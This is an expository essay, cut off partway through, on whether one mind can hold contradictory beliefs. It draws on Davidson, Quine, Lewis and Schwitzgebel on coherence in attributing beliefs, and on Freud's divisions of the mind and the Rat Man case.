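# Can one mind hold inconsistent beliefs? Freud's divided mind and the demand for coherence in attributing beliefs

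## What it is to believe contradictory things

To hold contradictory beliefs is to believe something and also believe the opposite. People often seem to do this, because they sincerely say one thing and then act as if it were false. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Eric Schwitzgebel describes a driver, Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. Ben realizes at once that he will have to take another road, but on each of the next two days he drives to the bridge before he remembers the email. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning although his new route passes the shop.

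If Ben's spouse asks him at breakfast whether the bridge is closed, he will sincerely say that it is, but on the road he behaves like someone who thinks it is open. Philosophers disagree about what a person like Ben believes. Some hold that he believes only what he says, others that he believes only what he acts on, that he switches between the two, or that he believes both. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't.

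These verdicts raise the more general question of whether one mind can hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time and, if it can, on what grounds anyone else could say so. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that it can, and he tried to explain how in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) and several later essays. He first met the difficulty that it is surprisingly easy to contradict oneself while describing someone else's contradiction.

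### Beliefs and what they are about

Philosophers usually classify belief as a *propositional attitude*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this is a relation between a thinker and a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain. Hoping that it will rain and doubting that it will rain are other attitudes to the same proposition. Belief differs from other attitudes mostly in its role in action. Someone who wants a beer and believes that there is beer in the fridge will, other things being equal, walk to the fridge. People can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Ben, for example, still believes that Paris is in France while he is asleep. Philosophers call such beliefs *standing* beliefs, and call those the thinker currently has in mind *occurrent* beliefs. On some current theories, a large language model might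 also have beliefs, so the question of whether one mind can hold inconsistent beliefs is not only about people.

Beliefs can be true or false, so they can conflict as statements do. Two beliefs are contradictory when one is the negation of the other. A larger set is inconsistent when its members cannot all be true, even if no two of them conflict. Ben might believe that he leaves home at half past eight, that the drive takes forty minutes, and that he will be at his desk by nine. Hardly anyone doubts that people have inconsistent beliefs like this, since the inconsistency takes some work to notice. The hard question is whether someone can hold two beliefs that obviously contradict each other.

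### Four statements about a bald man

Davidson's example, in *Deception and Division* (1986), is a man called D who deceives himself about his hair. One way to do this, Davidson suggests, is to choose the views and the lighting that make the hair look thicker. D can end up believing that he is not bald. But it is because he believes that he is bald that he bothers about the lighting in the first place, and if reality keeps reminding him, that belief has to stay at work for as long as he keeps up the effort. Davidson then sets out four statements:

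1. D has the belief that he is bald.
2. D has the belief that he is not bald.
3. D has the single belief that he is both bald and not bald.
4. D does not have the belief that he is bald.

In "D has the belief that he is not bald", the "not" is part of what D believes, whereas in "D does not have the belief that he is bald", it is part of what the describer is saying about D. If *p* stands for "D is bald" and B for "D has the belief that", the four statements are B*p*, B(not-*p*), B(*p* and not-*p*) and not-B*p*.

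B*p* and not-B*p* contradict each other. Anyone who asserts both says that D has a certain belief and does not have it, so the description is inconsistent, whatever D believes. B*p* and B(not-*p*) attribute two beliefs to D, and the conflict is between those beliefs rather than between the attributions. Similarly, a report that a newspaper listed a bridge as open on page two and closed on page five is consistent, even though the newspaper contradicts itself.

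Describing someone as believing both that he is bald and that he is not bald is contradictory only if believing that one is not bald *entails* not believing that one is bald. If it does, B(not-*p*) implies not-B*p*, so a describer who asserts both B*p* and B(not-*p*) is committed to both B*p* and not-B*p*. Davidson rejects the entailment, though he concedes in a later essay, *Who is Fooled?*, that there can scarcely be a better reason for supposing that someone does not believe he is stout than that he believes he is not stout. On his view, then, the one belief is excellent evidence that the other is missing, but other evidence can outweigh it, such as a fuss about lighting that would be inexplicable without the other belief.

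Schwitzgebel would not grant him even this much. For Schwitzgebel, believing something means having a cluster of dispositions, such as to say it, to act on it, and to take it for granted in reasoning. The cluster that goes with a proposition conflicts with the cluster that goes with its negation, so nobody can fit both clusters well, and nobody "determinately" believes both. He compares Ben and the others with a computer that crashes only after a print job. We can say exactly when it crashes, and calling it both reliable and unreliable only adds confusion.

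This quarrel is partly about what the word "belief" is for. If we use it to sum up a person's whole pattern of behaviour, there is only one pattern to describe, and if that pattern is mixed, the description should be too. That seems a good account of Ben, whose knowledge of the closure just doesn't show when he is driving. It fits D less well, because one of the opposed beliefs there is supposed to produce and sustain the other, and it is hard to say that without counting two beliefs.

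### From two beliefs to one

If D believes that he is bald and believes that he is not, it would also be a mistake to infer that he believes that he is bald and not bald. That inference relies on a principle called *agglomeration*, which says that whoever believes *p* and believes *q* also believes "*p* and *q*". The name comes from a debate about obligation, where the principle is that if I ought to do *a* and I ought to do *b*, then I ought to do *a* and *b*.

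Davidson argues that nothing a person could say or do would be good enough grounds for attributing to them a belief in a plain contradiction. Suppose D announces that he is and is not bald. His friends will take him to mean that he is bald only on top, or only by his brother's standards. They will try any other reading before concluding that he means exactly what he says, and Davidson thinks that conclusion would be their mistake. In *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985), he holds that a person can believe *p* and also believe not-*p*, but cannot believe (*p* and not-*p*) while appreciating that it has that form.

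Agglomeration, then, sometimes fails to describe what people believe, but it still holds as a norm. D ought to consider his two beliefs together and give one up, and his own standards require this, since he reasons that way about nearly everything else.

Caution about conjunctions does not excuse D. Gilbert Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, points out that a conjunction is often less probable than either of its parts. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of two unrelated things should be only 81 per cent sure of both, and might reasonably accept each without accepting the pair. But someone who is 90 per cent sure that he is bald should be only 10 per cent sure that he is not. Davidson allows that few self-deceivers are certain of both sides, and that they are usually just more inclined than not to believe each. Even then, their confidence in the two sides adds up to more than 100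 per cent.

Davidson thinks that if D did look at the two beliefs together, at least one of them would disappear. Kimberly Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, disagrees. She calls a set of beliefs *transparently inconsistent* when the believer is aware of all of them and aware that they clash, and she argues that we may sometimes be right to attribute such a set. She takes one example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which a smoker resolves to quit for the fourth time. The smoker's record is decent evidence that she will smoke again, but her resolution, which is up to her, gives her a different kind of reason to think she won't. Johnston finds it complicated to say which of the two the smoker should believe. It is not obvious that seeing both thoughts at once would make either of them go away.

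### What does not count

What looks like contradictory belief is often something else, most commonly a change of mind. Johnston notes that if someone asserts that lichen is a kind of moss and later denies it, we can assume that he learned something in between. Philosophers call inconsistency over time *diachronic* and inconsistency at a single time *synchronic*. Only the synchronic kind is puzzling. In Davidson's account, it requires that the conflicting beliefs are all present and in some sense all in operation at once.

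People can also contradict themselves without holding contradictory beliefs, for example by lying. Johnston imagines telling a friend who is afraid of fungus that lichen is moss, to get the friend to come hiking. Telling one person a lie and another the truth gives no reason to think that the speaker believes both. A pupil who guesses "Sydney" on Monday and "Canberra" on Tuesday may have had no belief about the capital of Australia on either day. A speaker can also affirm and deny the same sentence without conflict if the words change meaning, as when a shop is open (the door is unlocked) and not open (nobody is serving yet).

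Plain obtuseness does not amount to believing contradictory things either. Davidson recalls that he and a companion hired a guide in a Kenyan national park, and that he afterwards remarked on the guide's high voice, the skirt, and how odd a name "Helen" was for a man. He had all the evidence he needed to see that the guide was a woman. But unless he had considered that possibility and rejected it, he was not deceiving himself, and he held one silly belief rather than two contradictory ones.

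A quick change of mind cannot explain every apparent case of contradictory belief. Some philosophers explain Ben's case this way, saying that he believes the bridge is closed while he reads the email and stops believing it in the car. Schwitzgebel gives a good reply using another of his characters, Juliet. She is a white professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet in class her black students never look bright to her. She might underrate a black student's essay on that very subject while agreeing with its conclusion. She would then have both attitudes at once rather than alternating between them, though whether both are beliefs is still open.

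### Conflicting desires

People also want things they cannot have together, which is much less mysterious. Davidson imagines someone who, through no fault of his own, has promised to be in Addis Ababa on a certain date and has also promised to be in Bora Bora at the same time. He has a good reason to go to each place but cannot go to both. His situation is unfortunate, but he has made no mistake in logic, and logic does not determine where he should go.

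The traveller's conflict can look like a contradiction if we state his principles carelessly. If every act that keeps a promise is right and every act that breaks one is wrong, then flying to Addis Ababa, which keeps one promise and breaks another, is both right and wrong. Davidson says we should instead count keeping a promise as a reason for an act and breaking one as a reason against it, and there are reasons for and against almost everything we do. The traveller does become inconsistent if he judges that, all things considered, he ought to go to Addis Ababa, holds that one ought to act on such judgements, and flies to Bora Bora.

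The British philosopher Bernard Williams worked out the logic of such cases in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), where he compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011), Mathieu Beirlaen reconstructs the argument. The traveller ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, but cannot do both. By agglomeration, he ought to do both. But if "ought" implies "can", it is not the case that he ought to do both, which is a contradiction. Williams avoided it by giving up agglomeration. He said that a person in this position thinks that he ought to do each of the things but does not think that he ought to do both. The traveller cannot keep both promises because of how the world happens to be, and he could keep them if one had a different date, whereas no change in the world would make both of D's beliefs true.

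Beirlaen objects that Williams went too far in rejecting agglomeration. If Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and as a pacifist ought not to fight, then he ought to do the service. We can only reach this conclusion by combining the two obligations. Beirlaen would therefore let obligations agglomerate whenever it is possible to fulfil them together. Something similar must hold for belief. When Ben read the email, he combined "the bridge is closed" with "my route crosses the bridge" and concluded that he needed another route. A mind that never combined its beliefs could not reason at all, so Davidson has to explain why these particular beliefs stay apart, rather than simply say that beliefs do not agglomerate.

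### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, the system most textbooks teach, every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this *explosion*. The usual proof starts from a contradiction, such as that the bridge is closed and also not closed. Since the bridge is closed, either the bridge is closed or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either/or" statement needs only one true side. But the bridge is also not closed, so the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other statement. If people believed everything that follows from what they believe, D would therefore believe everything.

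Obviously he doesn't, and Harman explains why. Reasoning means changing one's beliefs, and the rules of logic, which cover only what follows from what, don't determine which beliefs to change. A person who sees that two of her beliefs lead to something absurd will often do better to drop one of them than to accept the absurdity. Most consequences are also too trivial to bother with, and a finite mind that stored as many as it could would have no room for anything else. Harman even thinks that someone who finds a contradiction in her beliefs, but lacks the time or ability to resolve it, should sometimes put up with it and try to keep it fairly isolated.

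Scientists have done much the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also included Maxwell's equations, which require an orbiting electron to radiate. Nobody went on to infer every possible claim about electrons from this contradiction. Some logicians conclude that the physicists must have relied on a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. On Harman's view, they did not need such a logic, because they could accept that every statement followed and still decline to infer it.

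So explosion does not show that contradictory beliefs are impossible. But Bohr's followers had a useful theory to protect, whereas D has only two short thoughts about his own head, a subject he cares about a great deal, so we still need to explain why he does not put them together. Davidson argued that something must be keeping them apart. To make sense of a person who believes obviously contradictory things, he thought, we have to treat the person's mind as divided into parts, much as Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, had done. Yet Davidson also held that we can find out what people believe only by finding them mostly consistent, because a belief's identity depends partly on its connections with other beliefs. Dividing the mind allows us to attribute contradictory beliefs to a person, but each contradiction we attribute weakens our grounds for saying what the person believes.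 Davidson recognized this conflict in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, where he wrote that the need to find people consistent is "opposed to the partitioning of the mind".

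## Why attributing beliefs requires coherence

Davidson took from the American philosopher W. V. Quine the idea that we must find people mostly consistent. Quine had reached it by thinking about translation. In 1960 he imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. The linguist can only watch what happens around the speakers, try out sentences on them, and note whether they assent or dissent. Quine called this *radical translation*. The French anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had held for a time that some peoples have a "prelogical" mentality and accept contradictions, and Quine asked what the linguist should make of this idea.

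Quine thought this absurd because of how the linguist would have to identify the words for "not" and "and". The word for "not" turns a short sentence that people assent to into one they dissent from, and vice versa. The word for "and" joins two short sentences into one that people assent to exactly when they would assent to each. Suppose the linguist reports that the speakers accept a sentence meaning "It is raining and it is not raining". If he has the right word for "and", they also assent to "It is raining" and to "It is not raining". But if he has the right word for "not", anyone who assents to "It is raining" dissents from "It is not raining". So he must have got at least one of the words wrong. We reason the same way about speakers of our own language, as the friends of Davidson's bald man, D, would if he announced that he was and was not bald.

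Strictly applied, Quine's test for "not" would also imply that anyone who assented separately to "I am bald" and "I am not bald" didn't mean "not" by the word. But Quine allowed that people get muddled by long sentences and sometimes behave incoherently, so the test describes how speakers use the word in general. A speaker can occasionally depart from this use and still mean "not". If she did so most of the time, the linguist would have no reason to translate her word as "not".

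### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson's larger task, which he called *radical interpretation*, was to find out from scratch what a person believes and wants and what her words mean. Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, quotes him as concluding that the interpreter must produce theories of belief and meaning at the same time. This is because whether a person accepts a sentence depends on both what it means to her and what she believes.

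Davidson's example is a learner who looks at a bull and says "That's a cow". She may mean what we mean by "cow" and be wrong about the animal, or she may use "cow" for bulls as well and be right. If we knew either what she meant or what she believed, we could work out the other, but we can't determine either from the remark alone.

Under the *principle of charity*, the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is largely right about her surroundings and that her beliefs largely fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats these as two principles, correspondence and coherence. Assuming that she is right lets the interpreter guess that a sentence she accepts only when cows are nearby has something to do with cows. Assuming coherence lets him test the guess against her other sentences. Davidson suggests finding out when she assents to "That's an udder".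 If she generally takes the lack of an udder as a reason to withdraw "cow", she probably mistook the bull for a cow. If it makes no difference to her, her word probably covers both cows and bulls.

Charity allows an interpreter to treat some of what a speaker says as false. The philosopher Neil Wilson, who named the principle in the late 1950s, imagined a man called Charles who makes five claims about "Caesar". Four of them, including the claim that Caesar conquered Gaul, are true of Julius Caesar. The fifth is that Caesar was married to Boadicea. Wilson advised taking "Caesar" to name whoever makes the most claims true. On this reading, Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

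In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* (1995), Davidson outlines what he calls the "official story" of how an interpreter could get from simple choices to a complete interpretation:

1. The interpreter observes which of two sentences a person would rather have true, without knowing what either sentence means.
2. From the pattern of these preferences, he identifies the words for "not", "and" and the other logical connectives.
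3. He then calculates how probable the person thinks each sentence is, and how much she wants it to be true.
4. He watches how the probabilities change with events that both of them can see. If she becomes confident of a certain sentence whenever the coffee is ready, he supposes that it means that the coffee is ready.
5. He works out her more theoretical words from what she treats as evidence for what.

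Nobody learns a language like this, and in real life we know a great deal about people before they speak. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor both complained that the procedure is a hopeless description of what linguists and children do, and Davidson replied that he had never meant it as one. He wanted to show that very thin evidence could in principle be enough to determine what someone thinks and means, and to find out what she would have to be like for that to work. He concluded that she would have to be rational, because the second and third steps depend on her rationality.

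### The desirability calculation

Davidson works through those two steps in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, using a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a sentence is how good it would be, from the person's point of view, for the sentence to be true. If two sentences cannot both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. For a sentence *s* and its negation, the two probabilities add up to 1, so

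des(*s* or not-*s*) = prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(not-*s*) × des(not-*s*).

The sentence "*s* or not-*s*" is a tautology, which means that it is true whatever happens. Nobody gains or loses by its being true, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0. Rearranging the equation then gives

prob(*s*) = 1 / (1 − des(*s*)/des(not-*s*)).

Suppose that *s* has desirability 3 and not-*s* has desirability −1. The probability of *s* is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. We would expect these values if *s* meant "The next card is a club" and the person stood to win three dollars if it was and lose one dollar if it wasn't. The interpreter can work out that she gives *s* a probability of 0.25 before he knows that it is about cards.

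He constructs the numbers 3 and −1 from her rankings rather than observing them directly. Suppose she would welcome the truth of two sentences equally, but would mind the first being false less than the second. She must then think the first less probable, because the smaller loss has to be more likely to balance the same gain.

Now suppose that *s* has desirability 3 and not-*s* has desirability 2. The formula gives 1/(1 − 1.5), which is −2. A probability can't be negative, so the interpreter can't attribute any degree of belief in *s* to her. She seems to think that both *s* and not-*s* would be better than average, although they are the only possibilities. The interpreter should suspect that he has misread her preferences, or that the word he took for "not" means something else, since he identified that word by looking for one with which this never happens.

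Perhaps someone could still have such preferences. A patient waiting for test results might say that she would be glad to hear that she was ill and glad to hear that she wasn't, but we would naturally take her to mean that she wants the waiting to end, which is a consistent desire. The calculation shows that someone's degrees of belief can be measured in this way only if their preferences fit the theory. Davidson admits that the theory allows no inconsistency, and that an interpreter needs "large doses" of charity to apply it to real people.

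### Lewis and Dennett

The American philosopher David Lewis starts from physical facts rather than sentences. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to know what he believes, desires and means. He asks how the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could discover them, and proposes six principles that any correct interpretation of Karl must more or less satisfy.

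Davidson's interpreter first finds out which sentences a person accepts. Lewis thought this put too much emphasis on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, including speech, and then to work out what Karl's words mean. This method still requires coherence, because one of the six principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. They can do that only if they are coherent enough for us to compare the expected value of his options.

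Lewis also has a more forgiving version of charity, which allows that Karl's beliefs may differ from ours because he has had different evidence. The beliefs we attribute to him should be roughly those he would reach from his evidence by a way of learning from experience that would also lead us from our evidence to roughly our own beliefs. So we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. Richard Grandy had proposed a similar *principle of humanity* in 1973, on which we assume that a person's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as ours are.

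But imagining oneself in someone else's place has limits. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, describe a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. The child can correctly think that his father has beliefs about this that the child doesn't understand. If attributing a belief to someone meant saying that he is in the state that would make me say the same thing, the child's thought would make no sense.

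In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis revised his account to allow that Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in the state that amounts to that belief in most human beings, even if we would never attribute the belief to him by studying him alone. Lewis compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain physical state amounts to having a particular number stored in a particular register. In the defective one, the state does not play its usual part, but we would still say that the number is in the register. Lewis adds that such cases must be exceptional, so a person can be badly incoherent and still have beliefs, provided that most people are not badly incoherent.

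Several interpretations may also do equally well but disagree. Lewis suggests that we could then credit Karl only with the attitudes on which they all agree or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns to him. He was writing about ties in general, but the second option would fit D's case. One good interpretation might assign D the belief that he is bald, and another the belief that he is not. D would then have both beliefs, although neither interpretation contained a contradiction.

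For Lewis, having a belief consists in the best interpretation of one's kind assigning it. Philosophers call this sort of view *interpretationism*, and it doesn't obviously rule out machines having beliefs. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett holds another version, in which attributing beliefs is a way of predicting behaviour. Fodor and Lepore quote him as saying that attributing beliefs to something gets us nowhere unless we also suppose that it believes what follows from them, because otherwise we could never rule out its doing something utterly stupid. For example, we expect Ben to take another road because we expect him to combine his beliefs.

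Ben did something stupid on two mornings, but this did not make him unpredictable in general. Fodor and Lepore argue that prediction requires much less coherence than Dennett supposes. It would be useful to know that someone believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" even if such people went on to believe *q* only 87 per cent of the time. We can also predict mistakes. If a chess player keeps falling for the same trap, we can expect him to fall for it again without knowing what is wrong with his planning, because we need only that his behaviour is regular.

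Dennett also argues that natural selection would favour creatures whose beliefs are mostly true, and therefore mostly consistent. Fodor and Lepore doubt the biology, but they also point out that the argument would show only that people evolved to believe mostly truths, not that a creature must do so to have beliefs at all. Prediction alone therefore gives only weak support to the demand for coherence.

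### The argument from holism

Davidson's main argument does not rest on prediction. It concerns what makes a belief the particular belief it is, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. A propositional attitude is the attitude it is because of its content.
2. It has that content partly because of its causes in the world, and partly because of its logical relations to the person's other attitudes.
3. If it lost most of those relations, it would therefore lose its content and would no longer be the same attitude.
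4. In someone whose attitudes were mostly inconsistent, most of those relations would be missing.
5. So nobody's attitudes can be mostly inconsistent.

The second premise is a form of *holism* about belief. Davidson illustrates it in *Incoherence and Irrationality* with the belief that it is about to rain. Someone who believes this and wants to stay dry will tend to act accordingly, for example by taking an umbrella. If she also believes that it never rains but it pours, she will expect a downpour. She might forget the umbrella once, but if she had no tendency to act or reason in any of these ways, there would be little reason to call her state a belief about rain.

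Davidson compares attributing beliefs with measurement. We cannot assign a weight to one object in isolation, because weights record how objects compare with each other. Measuring length assumes that if one thing is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. A single exception would ruin the theory of length. Attributing beliefs does not require such strict consistency. In Davidson's view, an attitude's content becomes less precise as its relations to other attitudes break down, and he gives no point at which that content disappears. D contradicts himself about his hair, but nearly all his beliefs about hair, mirrors and other people's opinions stay the same, so we still know what he is contradicting himself about.

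It is easy to require too many of these relations before attributing a belief. Gozzano quotes Davidson asking whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a very large, hot star, and Davidson asks whether people who believed none of this were certainly thinking about the earth. Surely they were thinking about the ground they stood on, and were wrong about its shape. Lewis's charity would let us say so, since we might have made the same mistake with their evidence. The part of Davidson's second premise that ties content to causes would also let us say so. In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson says that a very modest degree of holism is enough for his purposes.

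### Whose norms?

If the argument is right, certain norms of reasoning apply to anything that thinks. Davidson's examples are the basic principles of logic and decision theory, and the requirements to believe what all one's available evidence best supports and to do what one judges best, all things considered. Someone might reply that these are just Davidson's values. His own father would sometimes say "I'll contradict myself if I want to" when accused of contradicting himself.

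Davidson imagines a more careful objector, who wants to rent a house. A large house costs $1,000 a month, a medium one $800 and a small one $600. He prefers the large house to the medium one because the extra cost is fairly small, and prefers the medium to the small for the same reason. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because the difference in cost is then big enough to matter more than the space. These preferences are inconsistent according to decision theory, and whichever house he picks, he prefers another.

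The renter answers that those are Davidson's standards, not his, and that he will take the large house if he can have any of the three. Davidson objects that he prefers the small house to the large one. The renter replies that this is true only when those two are the only choices, and that he prefers the large house when the medium one is also available.

This is a good answer, and Davidson does not claim to refute it. He could say that it is irrational to change one's mind about two houses because a third is available, but he concedes that he might have trouble explaining why. He could also try to show that the renter will lose money. If the renter had the small house, he might pay a little to exchange it for the medium one, pay again to exchange that for the large one, and pay once more to get the small one back. But this assumes that the renter considers the houses two at a time, and he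 has said that he chooses differently when all three are available. Davidson admits that arguments of this kind need many questionable assumptions.

He decides instead that it was a mistake to ask the renter to accept decision theory. He thinks everyone already subscribes to its principles, whether they know it or not, so anyone who violates them violates his own principles. He then takes back the word "subscribe", since it suggests that people could have decided otherwise. A creature that can make decisions at all already reasons largely by the basic norms, because otherwise it would have no beliefs or preferences to base decisions on.

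This argument works better against someone who rejects logic altogether than against the renter. The renter's preferences are unusual, but we understand them completely and know which house he would take from any selection. Davidson says there is no definite list of basic principles and that he may have drawn the line in the wrong place. The rule the renter breaks may not be one that every thinker must follow.

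Davidson concludes that someone who breaks a norm no thinker can lack is breaking one of their own norms. He gives an example from his years at Princeton, when he walked into the house next door by mistake and found his neighbour's wife there. When she offered him a drink, he thought she was being exceptionally kind, and he supposed that his wife had rearranged the furniture and bought some more. He only began to realize his mistake when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own. As with the guide in Kenya, the truth had not occurred to him. But he had reasoned badly by his own standard, because he normally thought that someone who needs such strange explanations should look for a better one. Davidson holds that all genuine irrationality is like this. A belief in flying saucers, however odd it seems to others, is irrational only if it conflicts with the believer's other beliefs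 or principles.

The argument from holism shows at most that people conform to the norms most of the time, which may be only a habit. A man who usually takes the bus does not violate a principle of his own when he walks. Davidson sees this problem, and requires that the principle, like the conflicting beliefs, be in operation when the person violates it. That requirement needs a further argument, and his division of the mind is meant to supply part of it.

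### Could beliefs stand alone?

Fodor and Lepore reject the second premise. They defend *atomism*, the view that a belief can have its content regardless of what else the person believes. On this view, a creature could in principle have just one belief. In *Who is Fooled?*, Davidson agrees that if they are right, any degree of inconsistency is possible. We could add D's belief that he is not bald to his belief that he is bald without changing either, and do the same with all his other beliefs.

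An atomist needs another account of what gives thoughts their content. Fodor sketches one in the London Review of Books, reviewing Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. Roughly, a thought is about mice if mice cause it and would still cause it in similar circumstances. Fodor also objects to drawing conclusions about thinkers from what interpreters need. The crucial facts about the origin of the universe may be too far away or too long ago for astronomers to discover, and he sees no reason why the facts about a person's thoughts must be within an interpreter's reach either. If he is right, a person may be less consistent than an interpreter would require.

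Other philosophers sympathetic to Davidson share some of this doubt. According to Kirk Ludwig, Davidson's conclusions follow if any speaker can in principle interpret any other in any environment, but Ludwig and Lepore think a weaker principle is enough to explain why language is public. Piers Rawling agrees with them that radical interpretation is not possible. These objections weaken the argument from what an interpreter needs more than the argument from holism, whose premises don't mention an interpreter.

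Davidson also cannot establish that beliefs must be coherent by defining them that way. Fodor and Lepore invent the word "shmeliefs" for states that are like beliefs except that they do not have to be mostly true or rational. If a wildly incoherent person has no beliefs by definition, she may still have shmeliefs, and it would be hard to tell them from beliefs. Davidson has to show that no state of any kind could have content without being connected to other states.

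Davidson replies that causes alone do not settle what a thought is about. When a lion causes a thought, so do the light from the lion and the stimulation of the eye, so we need some reason to say that the thought is about the lion rather than the light or the stimulation. Reacting reliably to something is also not the same as having a concept of it. Davidson remarks that he could easily learn to pick out planets, as small lights that do not twinkle, without having a clear idea of what a planet is. To have the concept, he would need to connect it with other concepts and understand that he could apply it wrongly. Fodor would answer that we can identify the right cause by asking what would happen in other circumstances. For example, if a person would still have the thought when the mouse was not a pest, she is not merely thinking about pests.

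Causation may be enough to explain thoughts of mice, but it is hard to see how it could explain thoughts of negation, since nothing in the world causes them in the way that mice cause thoughts of mice. It seems that one of D's two beliefs is the negation of the other because he generally rejects one member of such a pair when he accepts the other. Quine's linguist looks for the same pattern. One can be a holist about "not" and an atomist about mice, and Henry Jackman points out that Davidson himself combines holism at one level with atomism at another. Even on such a mixed view, nobody could contradict himself all the time, because if he did, his thoughts would no longer include negations. But this requires much less coherence than Davidson asks for, since someone could use "not" correctly and still ignore most of her evidence, act against her own judgement, and rarely put her beliefs together.

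## Freud's divisions of the mind

Freud developed the idea of a divided mind while trying to explain his patients' symptoms. In April 1896 he told a society of psychiatrists and neurologists in Vienna that every neurosis originates in the real sexual abuse of the patient in childhood. According to *Beside One's Self* (Cavell, 1998), he was revising this theory in his letters by May 1897. He now thought that hysterical patients were keeping their own impulses out of mind, rather than memories of what someone had done to them, so the conflict he wanted to explain was between a person's own desires. His supporters have praised him for following the evidence, while his critics have accused him of abandoning a truth that would have ruined him.

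Over the next forty years Freud divided the mind in several ways. Most of his divisions separate wishes from other wishes, or from what the person knows and approves of. He met patients with contradictory beliefs quite early, but he didn't describe a division that fits a case like Davidson's bald man, D, well until near the end of his life.

### Wishes that do not cancel

Freud's simplest argument for unconscious thought uses hypnosis. In *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912), he describes a physician who orders a hypnotized man to do something half an hour after waking. The man wakes up, behaves normally, and at the set time feels an impulse to do it and acts without knowing why. Since the order produced the action, Freud argues, the idea of the order must have been "active and unconscious at the same time". He thought hysterical patients were full of such ideas, a theory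 he credited first to the French psychologist Pierre Janet. For example, a woman might vomit because of an idea that she was pregnant, without being aware of the idea.

Such an idea differs from an ordinary standing belief, such as Ben's belief that Paris is in France, which he can bring to mind whenever he likes. LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* (2010) points out that Freud separates the two cases at the start of his essay *The Unconscious* (1915). Freud assigned thoughts that are merely latent, and otherwise just like conscious ones, to a system he called the preconscious. Others belong to the system he called the unconscious, and repression keeps them there. Repression prevents an idea from becoming conscious but does not destroy it, as Freud explains in the opening lines of *Das Unbewusste*, the German text of the essay. He had already applied this to dreams in 1900, in *Wish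 Fulfillment and Arousal by Dreams*, supposing that a wish someone has during the day and then repudiates may pass from the preconscious into the unconscious and survive there.

Freud held that a "censorship" controls the border between the two systems. In his introductory lectures of 1916 and 1917, he compared the unconscious to a large entrance hall crowded with impulses, next to a small drawing room where consciousness sits. A watchman stands in the doorway, inspects each impulse, and turns back those he dislikes. Freud admitted the picture was crude but thought it close to the truth.

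According to the 1915 essay, the unconscious also works by different rules. It consists mainly of wishes, which exist side by side without affecting one another. If two wishes with incompatible aims become active together, neither weakens the other, and they may combine in a compromise that partly satisfies both. The unconscious has no negation, no doubt and no degrees of certainty. It takes no account of time and very little account of external reality.

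Freud's best illustration is one of his own dreams. A patient he calls Irma was still in pain after he had treated her, and he dreamed a series of explanations: the pains were her own fault for rejecting his advice, they had a physical cause that was not his business, and a colleague had given her a careless injection. Each explanation cleared Freud of blame, but they could not all be true. He compared himself to a man whose neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man replies that he returned it undamaged, that it already had the hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it.

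The unconscious described in the 1915 essay contains opposed wishes rather than contradictory beliefs. If it contains no negation, nobody can have an unconscious belief that he is *not* bald. The opposed wishes are more like the conflict of the traveller who had promised to be in two places at once, except that the traveller knows he has to choose, whereas nothing in Freud's unconscious compares the wishes. They become contradictory only when someone puts them into words, as Freud did when he wrote down his dream.

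### The Rat Man

The patient who came nearest to believing contradictory things was a young lawyer who consulted Freud in 1907. Freud published the case two years later. During military exercises, a captain had told the lawyer about a punishment in which rats bored into the victim's body. The lawyer could not get rid of the thought that this would happen to the woman he loved and to his father. Freud was then surprised to learn that the father had died years before.

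Freud's patient, known as the Rat Man, had never forgotten that his father was dead. But when he heard a good joke he would think that he must tell his father, and when someone knocked he would think that his father had come. While studying for an examination, he used to stop work between midnight and one o'clock and open the front door as if his father were standing outside. He would then return to the hall and expose himself in front of the mirror. According to Freud, the father had complained of his son's laziness and would be pleased to find him studying so late, and exposing himself was an act of defiance. Cavell describes him as acting on the belief that his father was watching, although he knew that his father was dead.

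The episode with the door does not by itself prove that the Rat Man believed his father was alive. He told Freud that he would have been glad to see his father's ghost, and someone can hope to see a person's ghost while believing that person is dead. His fears also sometimes extended to the next world, where even a dead man might be in danger.

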